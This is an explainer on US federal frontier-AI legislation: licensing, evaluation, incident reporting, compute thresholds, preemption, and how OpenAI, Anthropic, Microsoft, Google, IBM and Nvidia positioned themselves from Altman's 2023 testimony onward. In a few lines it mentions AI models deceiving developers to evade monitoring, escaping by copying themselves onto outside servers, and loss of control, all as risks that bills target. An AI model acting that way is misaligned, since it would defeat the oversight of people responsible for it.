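# From Altman's 2023 licensing testimony to AI companies' positions on later federal frontier AI bills

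## What a federal frontier AI law can require, and how to read a company's position on it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what current technology can do. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and at the end of 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on how they develop or release them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable systems. Members of both parties have since written bills that would place very different duties on developers. An executive who favoured "licensing" in 2023 and a company that favours "independent verification" in 2026 may both say they support federal regulation but have quite different laws in mind.

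### The duties, from the mildest to the strictest

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan that describes how the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, what results would lead it to hold the model back, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone who has them run a copy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would require larger developers to publish and follow such a plan. The government would set the plan's minimum contents, and the Attorney General could seek fines or a court order against a developer that broke its plan. The company would still decide whether to release a model.

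Incident reporting applies after something has gone wrong. Under the same bill, a developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about events such as stolen weights, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If lives were at immediate risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. A report can give an official a reason to act, but the reporting requirement doesn't give officials the power to stop a release.

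The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement is easy to mistake for licensing because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the bill gives the official who receives it no ground for rejecting a complete one, so a company that files and pays can go ahead.

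An independent audit may check either whether a developer follows its safety plan or whether the plan is any good. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. Large developers face a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest face continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It can recommend corrections, which the developer must answer within fourteen days, but it cannot block a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to the feature that most often causes confusion, which is that the bill requires licences for assessors but not for developers.

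Mandatory evaluation gives the government access to the model. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark and does not authorise the Energy Secretary to refuse a model that tests badly. *Review* (2025), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, concluded that the bill grants no formal regulatory oversight, but that demanding information under threat of a penalty amounts to a de facto regulatory scheme. That seems fair, because an official who can say that a developer's materials are incomplete can probably delay a launch,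 whatever the test results.

Evaluation can also be voluntary. The main federal body for testing models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that CAISI rests on a decision by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rather than a statute. It therefore has no law of its own that lets it compel a company to submit a model. Roll Call (2026) reported that a 2026 executive order also set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A company can praise CAISI's testing without accepting a legal duty to be tested.

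Requiring approval before release moves the decision from the company to an official. A Senate bill of December 2024, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), comes close to this. A developer would run a government-designed evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and submit the results. A Commerce official could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison. The text does not expressly tell a developer to wait during the review, and it leaves timelines to later regulations. As written, then, the bill lets the official block a release but does not require the developer to get approval first. That distinction might make little practical difference to a company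 planning a launch.

A revocable licence is stricter still, because the government can withdraw it after a model is released. According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the May 2023 hearing, witnesses proposed an agency that would certify systems as safe before deployment and revoke the licence of a company that later broke the safety standards. A licensing law can also require a developer to get a permit before training a model.

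One power in the FRONTIER Act does not fit on this ladder. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at a hearing. Unlike under a licensing law, a company could release a model unless the government acted to stop it. The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could consistently support this arrangement and oppose licensing.

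### Whom a compute threshold covers

Most of these bills decide whom they cover by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The usual line is 10²⁶, a one followed by 26 zeros. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the model afterwards. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

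6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶

That is 5 percent over the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below it. The developer might still be covered by the FRONTIER Act, which also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the main training run. Another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of this further training would put the model over the threshold.

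A "universal" rule here binds every developer above the threshold and no one below it, largely regardless of nationality. The 2024 Senate bill covers a model that is "accessible to users in the United States", wherever its developer trained it, and the 2025 bill applies to systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese or French laboratory with American customers would have the same duties as OpenAI, though a fine is harder to collect from a firm with no American assets. A start-up that trains small models would have no duties. The FRONTIER Act adds revenue and spending tests so that its heavier duties reach only the biggest firms.

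Companies have a commercial reason to care whether a rule also applies to their competitors. A developer that voluntarily delays a launch for safety testing loses time to rivals that don't, and a universal rule removes that disadvantage, at least among firms above the law's threshold. So when a company says it would accept strict duties if its competitors had to accept them too, readers can test that claim against its position on a specific bill that would impose such duties on all of them.

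The threshold is a rough proxy, though. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year, while better training methods let some reach the same abilities without crossing it. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the 2025 Senate bill, Congress would have to vote to change the definition.

### Preemption, and why a company may want a federal law for its sake

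Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. If the two directly conflict, federal law prevails even if Congress has written nothing about preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, which is full preemption, or set a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but allows stronger ones.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the state laws concerned: California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws. In November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would replace the bar with a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband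 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a failed Utah bill that would have applied to developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its heaviest duties, a public safety plan and incident reports to a state office within 15 days, would have fallen on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Utah could not impose such duties under the original FRONTIER Act, but it could under a federal floor if its version were more protective than the federal one.

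The industry's case for a single rule is about cost and predictability. At a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He argued that the industry wanted one consistent standard across 50 states. CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accepted that federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress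 to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary preemption rule.

A company that already complies with California's law gives up little by accepting a similar federal duty, and full preemption would spare it from whatever other states enact next. If it endorses a bill that contains both, an observer can learn almost nothing about which of the two it wanted. Its position on a proposal that contains only one of them is better evidence, such as a state bill with the same duty, a federal bill that sets minimum duties and lets states go further, or a proposal to block state laws without putting any duties in their place.

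### From draft to signature

A federal bill often begins as a discussion draft, which members of Congress publish for comment before introducing the bill. Obernolte and Trahan published one in June 2026, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that the bill was then referred to two House committees.

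A committee can hold hearings on a bill, amend it and vote to send it on, but it usually takes no action. Even a bill that the committee approves may not advance further. In December 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a broadband permitting bill by 26 votes to 24. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of most House debates, scheduled a meeting on the bill for the following April and then postponed the meeting. By late November the bill had gone no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026). Similarly, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

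The House and the Senate must pass the same text before the President can sign it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Bills that have not become law before that Congress convenes lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

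The weight of a company's support for a bill depends on the bill's stage. A letter in favour of a bill that is about to reach a vote is a firmer commitment than praise for a discussion draft, which commits the company to little because everyone expects the text to change.

### Six kinds of company position

The following scale separates what companies have actually said about a proposal.

| Position | What counts | Limits |
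|---|---|---|
| Endorsement in full | The company publicly backs a named bill as written | Covers that version only; an amendment can undo it |
| Support for a provision | The company backs one duty or clause | Leaves open whether it would accept the whole bill |
| General call for regulation | The company asks for federal rules without backing a text | Compatible with opposing every bill on offer |
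| No public position found | A search turns up no statement for or against | Evidence of neither support nor opposition |
| Opposition | The company objects to a named bill or duty | The reason matters: it may dislike only one clause |
| Opposition through a trade association | A group to which the company belongs objects | Individual members may disagree |

Opposition through an association needs its own row because an association's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than a letter the company signs itself. When CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a state AI bill in May 2026, it wrote on behalf of an industry, and the letter does not show which members wanted the veto or how strongly. A company can also pay dues to a group that fights a bill while its own executives speak favorably of regulation. Both facts belong in the record.

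Silence is even harder to interpret. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, and that CCIA was not among them. This does not show that CCIA opposes the bill, because a sponsor's list shows only who agreed to be quoted in support. An organization missing from it might dislike the bill, be negotiating amendments in private, or see no point in using its influence on a bill that may never get a vote. Lobbying disclosures do not resolve the question, because they name the bills a company lobbied on but need not include its position. Silence does not establish consent either, since a company that expects a bill to die in committee has no need to oppose it publicly.

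## May 2023: what Altman and other company leaders asked for

Altman made his licensing proposal on May 16, 2023, to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the session, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the technology. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Senator Dick Durbin's surprise at hearing large companies "plead with us to regulate them."

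The two companies at the hearing disagreed about whether AI needed a new agency at all, and Google came out against one a few weeks later, though Durbin's remark could give the impression that the industry had agreed on what it wanted. Blumenthal was more wary than Durbin. He said near the end that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules," and then dislike every rule proposed, though he thought these witnesses were sincere.

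### Altman's three reforms

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency could revoke licences and would make sure developers complied with safety standards.

Second, he proposed standards centred on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. Third, he would require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether a model met the stated thresholds, such as a required percentage on a particular question.

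Together, these proposals amount to approval before release and a revocable licence, so a company could not lawfully launch a model that failed a test, even if the company thought the test was bad.

Altman had already said much the same to Senator Lindsey Graham. Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He also agreed that an AI licensing agency should be able to withdraw a licence, which Graham described as taking a company out of business.

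But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today." He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and he said that might take a long time. So GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have needed a licence. This made the proposal easier for OpenAI to support, since it would have restricted products the company had yet to build. The position was also reasonable for someone who thought the serious dangers lay ahead.

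### What he put in writing

Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was more cautious. In it, he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. This wording allows for registration alone, which gives officials no power to refuse permission.

If tests showed that a new model could copy itself onto outside servers, the system Altman described to Kennedy would bar the company from deploying it, while registration alone would let the company deploy it after filing the paperwork. Altman's statement also called for internal and external testing before release, with published results, so his version of registration would have come with other duties. If Congress made the safety standards binding, the government could punish a company for releasing a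 model that failed them.

Five weeks after the hearing, Altman (2023) answered senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*. This time he supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models.

| Occasion | Main requirement | New agency? | Revocable licence? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared statement for May 16 | Licensing or registration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Internal and external tests before release |
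| Opening remarks, May 16 | Licensing and testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No detail |
| Reply to Kennedy, May 16 | Licensing | Yes | Yes | Model must pass specific tests before deployment |
| Written answers, June 22 | Registration, disclosure and licensing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Licensees could have to assess risks before deployment |

Altman repeated the licensing proposal in writing in June, when he had time to reconsider, so it was more than an improvised reply to an insistent senator. But he mentioned the agency and the power to revoke licences only in his spoken answers. Those were the parts that made the news. PBS's *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* described a proposal for "a U.S. or global agency" that could take a company's licence away.

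The June answers also changed, or at least made less clear, who would do the testing. Altman wrote that the law could require licensees to "perform pre-deployment risk assessments" and adopt up-to-date safeguards. That sounds like a licence for the company, which would then assess its own models. He compared it to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, which work differently. A bank needs a charter to operate but not approval for each loan, whereas a drug company needs approval for each new drug. Under a system like banking's, an AI developer would apply once and then be supervised continuously. Approval for each model, as with drugs, could delay every major launch.

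### Compute or capability

Senator Jon Ossoff said any such law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman offered two, and said the easiest would be a threshold for the amount of compute that went into a model. That threshold would have to change over time, and might need to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would not let officials make that adjustment.

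Altman preferred the second approach, which he called harder to carry out but more accurate. Congress would list abilities, and any model that had them would need a licence. He asked to send Ossoff a considered list later, but when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that can persuade or manipulate people, changing their behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents.

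The first example is hard to reconcile with what he told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that the ability of models like OpenAI's to manipulate and persuade was one of his "areas of greatest concern," with an election coming the following year. Marcus cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, which found that opinionated language models change their users' views. Read literally, Altman's persuasion test might have required a licence for GPT-4. He was speaking off the cuff and presumably had something much more powerful in mind, but a statute would have to set a threshold for persuasion.

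A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, but can't test its abilities until the model exists. A capability threshold can therefore govern release fairly well, but a law that requires a licence for training has to use compute, or a forecast of capability, to determine which developers must apply. Altman wanted the licence to cover both development and release. While rejecting a six-month pause on training, he also told Hawley that what mattered was safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training," but he didn't explain how that would work.

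One solution would be to use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which models need permission. Altman didn't propose this at the hearing, and in his June answers he listed how to define the covered models among the "many open questions."

### Small firms, open-source work and other countries

Altman repeatedly said that a licence should not burden small developers. He told Ossoff that the law should leave room for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the risks of creating an agency, Altman said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", and on Google and the few others in the lead. He thought smaller developers could follow lighter rules but should not be fully exempt, because a smaller model could still cause great harm.

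Marcus agreed with Altman's answer and also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. He described rules that would achieve little except to impose costs that "only the big players" could meet. Senator Cory Booker worried about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected that only a few firms would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer developers to watch.

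A high threshold protects a start-up that intends to stay small but does less for one that hopes to compete with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence when it became a serious rival. Exempting small firms therefore doesn't fully answer the objection that licensing would keep competitors out, though this doesn't show that Altman proposed it for that purpose.

Altman's assurances about open-source work also left out the hardest case, a very capable model whose weights anyone can download. If the government withdrew a licence for such a model, it could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but people who already had one could keep running it. Altman said in his prepared statement that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, and gave outside developers access through its own service, where it could watch for misuse. OpenAI could therefore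 comply with an order to withdraw a model far more easily than a company that published its weights.

Altman said the United States should act first on AI rules but would eventually need "something global." He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. He admitted the idea might sound naive but thought American influence over the supply of advanced chips could bring other countries into negotiations. When Graham raised China, Altman said the controls need not come from a world organization as long as they had global effect.

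The first danger of regulation that Altman gave Welch was that an agency might slow down American industry and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress. At this stage he treated this danger as something to consider when designing a licence, not as a reason to oppose one.

Preemption hardly came up, and neither Altman nor Montgomery asked the senators to override state AI laws. Marcus came closest to the industry's later argument for a single national rule when he said that companies would not want to train a separate model for each country, or one for Missouri and another for California.

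### IBM against a new agency, Marcus for earlier review

Montgomery wanted "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the underlying technology. Companies would have stricter duties for riskier uses, with the strictest including assessing a system's performance and testing it for bias. They would also have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. A business that used AI to screen job applicants might face strict rules, but the developer of the general-purpose model behind the tool would not need permission to release the model.

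When Graham asked her whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Asked about licences, she said some tools might need one. She later told Senator Chris Coons that she would rely on existing regulators because the country shouldn't delay action on present harms while it built something new. She accepted his point that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers.

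She softened further when Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialized agency, answering, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she said Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate AI's uses and understand new risks, and ended with "So, yes." Her answers were too vague to count as support for Altman's plan. IBM wanted to start with existing regulators but did not rule out an agency later.

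Hirono identified the main weakness of IBM's proposal to regulate AI by use. The same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so it is hard to decide how such a law should treat a general-purpose model. IBM's approach could still hold people and companies accountable for misusing a model, but it would do much less about a model that was dangerous in almost anyone's hands, which was the kind Altman wanted to license.

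Marcus supported an agency and wanted it to act sooner than Altman wanted. He proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. The developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge the argument. After release, a monitoring agency could recall the product. He also asked for public funding for research on trustworthy AI.

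Marcus's proposed review depended on how many people would use the product. He was comfortable with experiments on a million or even ten million people, but not with a release to a hundred million without outside review. His rule could therefore have applied to widely used chatbots in 2023, whatever their capabilities, while Altman's was meant for future systems.

To support his case, Marcus cited OpenAI's recent release of plugins that connected ChatGPT to other software. Within weeks, outside programmers had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let AI systems use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said that an external agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before a company released a product of that kind. The example also shows a limit of his approach, because nobody can recall an open-source program from everyone who has copied it, and its developers may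 not know in advance how many people will use it.

Some senators had doubts about an agency too. Hawley said regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that without money and scientific expertise, any new agency would be unable to keep up with the companies' own scientists. Hawley nevertheless joined Blumenthal in outlining a licensing plan four months later.

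### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in the following weeks

On May 22, six days after the hearing, Altman published *Governance of Superintelligence* with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority for such systems, modelled on the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, which went beyond anything Altman had asked of the Senate.

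The post proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold from these rules, so that companies and open-source projects could build them without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. It described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies. As a first step, it suggested, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the future authority might require, and individual countries could follow with their own rules. The proposal was far-reaching, but it set no deadline and asked Congress for nothing that year.

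On May 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented a more practical plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which backed a new agency and licences for what the company called highly capable foundation models. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it before release. Monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft described compute as a workable but imperfect way to decide which models needed a licence, and expected it to become less reliable as training grew more efficient. Altman had told Ossoff something similar.

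The blueprint added a second licence, for the data centres where companies train and run these models. Operators would have to meet security standards and know who was using their machines. This would help with enforcement, since a large training run is easier to find and stop at the data centre than in a developer's software. The licence would also have covered Microsoft's own cloud business and those of its main competitors. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside backer, so the two companies' agreement on licensing is weaker evidence of a common industry view than agreement between independent rivals would be.

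Google, by contrast, opposed a "Department of AI" in its June 12 reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Google favoured a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. As the hub, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, would advise the regulators that already oversaw fields such as health care and finance. Those regulators would apply the rules. Google argued that they understood the risks in their own fields better than a new central agency could.

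Under Google's arrangement, regulators could set strict rules for an AI system that diagnoses patients or approves loans. But NIST does not issue licences, and bank and medical regulators have no general authority over a general-purpose chatbot. Unless Congress gave one of these agencies new powers, nobody could refuse permission for a frontier model itself. Google's position was therefore much closer to IBM's than to Microsoft's.

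The split also makes it harder to explain support for licensing purely as an attempt to shut out competitors. Google could have afforded a licence as easily as OpenAI and had as much reason to fear new rivals, yet it opposed the agency that would have issued one.

### What Altman left open

Altman never said who would decide whether to grant a licence. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the system, he answered, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. He didn't say whether the agency would have one head or a commission, or how it would recruit experts that AI companies also wanted to hire. He also didn't say who would choose and pay the independent auditors, which affects how independent they would be.

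It was just as uncertain which tests a model would have to pass before release. After the hearing, Kennedy asked for a specific list. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own process and enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the company's published account of the risks it had looked for and how it had tried to reduce them. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models similar to those already on the market. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model must refuse. At other times it released a model once its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a point it considered safe enough.

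That candid answer reflected how little agreement there was in 2023 about how to measure these dangers. But it was very different from the fixed thresholds Altman had described to Kennedy in May. If OpenAI relied partly on judgment, a licensing agency would probably have to do the same, and companies would find its decisions harder to predict.

Altman also didn't give a timetable for the review or say whether a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after it finished training. If a 90-day official review, the limit in the December 2024 Senate bill, had begun only after that testing ended, GPT-4 would have launched about three months later. A review that ran alongside the company's tests might have caused little or no delay.

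He said nothing about appeals. A company that lost its licence would want to know what evidence the agency needed, whether it could get a hearing before an independent judge, and whether its model could stay on the market during an appeal. For a developer with millions of customers, the last question might matter most, because winning in court a year later would not bring back customers who had moved to a competitor.

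## June 2023 to December 2024: the first Senate licensing proposals and the companies' replies

On September 8, 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a federal AI law centred on licensing. The outline specified what a company would have to do to qualify for a licence, which Altman had left open in May, but it did not address other questions he had left open, including appeals. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The outline was a short list of aims, so a company could praise it without accepting any particular wording.

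### What the outline would have required

The U.S. Senate outline would require a company to register with an independent oversight body if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, the company would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general could also enforce the rules. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture, which Hawley had worried about in May.

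The senators went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, as he had told Hirono that he didn't want licences for models as capable as those already on the market. They also set no compute threshold or capability test, so it is hard to tell which other systems would have needed a licence. A start-up selling face-matching software to shops might have needed one, though the software posed none of the dangers Altman had described.

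It is also unclear what the oversight body could have refused. The listed conditions concern a company's procedures, not its test results. A developer could test thoroughly, find that its new model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, and still meet every condition. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, a commentary from an advocacy group that wanted licensing, took the plan to require developers to apply for and receive a licence. That is the natural reading, but it describes something closer to licensing a company, as a bank charter does, than to approving each product, as drug regulators do.

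The rest of the outline went well beyond frontier models. People harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI. The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate models. Providers would label deepfakes, and a public database would record serious failures. Consumers would get notice when AI made a decision about them and a right to have a person review it. The outline also called for strict limits on generative AI involving children.

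The senators did not propose to preempt state law. A company that liked the licence might therefore have disliked much of the rest of the outline, especially the lawsuits. Its praise for the whole outline needs checking against the parts it chose to discuss.

### Anthropic's position in July

On July 25, about six weeks before the outline appeared, the same subcommittee had heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Two academic researchers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, also testified (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The law firm Crowell & Moring described "bipartisan unanimity" at the hearing about the need to regulate (*The Future is Here*, 2023). Days earlier, the Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta,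 Microsoft and OpenAI.

Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent about six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether its models could help someone cause large-scale harm. He testified that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought that if progress continued at the same rate, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in the missing steps within two or three years.

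He recommended that new models pass rigorous safety tests before public release, with outside testers and government national security experts taking part. He compared this to how society treats cars and aeroplanes. He also wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the servers that hold finished models, and to pay for research into how to measure what models can do.

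Amodei stressed the test rather than a permit, but requiring a model to pass a test before release amounts to requiring approval before release. That placed Anthropic nearer to Altman than to IBM or Google. Amodei's prepared recommendations did not include a licence that an agency could revoke, so a model that passed and later proved dangerous would have needed some other remedy. In its June 2023 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Anthropic had also suggested that developers register large training runs with the government in advance, a milder duty that would notify officials but not let them block the runs.

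Amodei acknowledged that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, which weakened his own proposal. An unreliable test could make a dangerous model seem safe or needlessly delay a useful, harmless one. He saw this as a reason to fund better tests, but an opponent of mandatory approval could use it to argue that Congress should wait until the tests worked.

### Microsoft endorses the licence

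Brad Smith of Microsoft testified before the subcommittee on September 12, four days after the senators released their outline. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the outline "a strong and positive step" and said Microsoft supported its approach to licensing. He repeated the proposal in Microsoft's May blueprint for two licences, one for developers of the most capable models and another for the data centres that run them.

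Smith's spoken answers were blunter than his written testimony. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios and compared it to a driving licence. He said a company could not make a frontier model available "until you pass through that gate." His written testimony said licensees "may" have to test extensively before release, notify officials of large training runs and accept controls on deployment. Smith also noted that Congress had "critical consequences and details" to think through, including the effect on open-source models. Altman had also been firmer when speaking to senators than in his prepared text.

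Smith didn't want one agency to regulate everything. He would leave drug approval, for example, with the Food and Drug Administration. He hoped that countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations, so that a model approved in one place could launch in another, much as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. For AI that runs power grids or other critical infrastructure, he wanted developers to build in a "safety brake" that could detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down, and operators to test the brake regularly.

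But Smith never said what test result should keep a model off the market, how long a review could take or how much compute would bring a model under the law. On liability, he agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 with something better suited to AI, but his written testimony did not address the private right to sue. GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes* described him as agreeing with the outline "in principle." That is roughly accurate, since Microsoft supported one provision strongly and the others in general terms, and there was no bill to endorse.

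Microsoft also stood to gain from part of what it proposed. Smith wanted developers of highly capable models to have a duty to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. Microsoft already ran one of the world's largest cloud businesses and could expect to qualify for a licence. A smaller provider might not, and would then lose any customer building a frontier model. There is also a serious security case for the rule, because thieves who get into a poorly protected data centre can copy a model's weights.

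At the hearing, Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13. Smith declined, saying that an eighth grader might use the tool to learn algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

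Hawley had identified a real difference between supporting a future rule, which demands little of a company, and making an immediate commitment, which affects its product the next day. But Smith's reluctance doesn't prove that his support for licensing was insincere. An age limit that only Microsoft adopted would send young users to its competitors, while a law would bind those competitors too. He also said that his colleagues didn't want him announcing policy without talking to them first, which is an ordinary reason for an executive to be cautious.

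### Nvidia prefers rules by sector

William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, testified beside Smith. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large models, and Dally told the senators that more than 40,000 companies used its platforms. He also mentioned licensing, but he applied it to AI services in high-risk sectors, which he said "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary." Lower-risk applications, he said, might need less.

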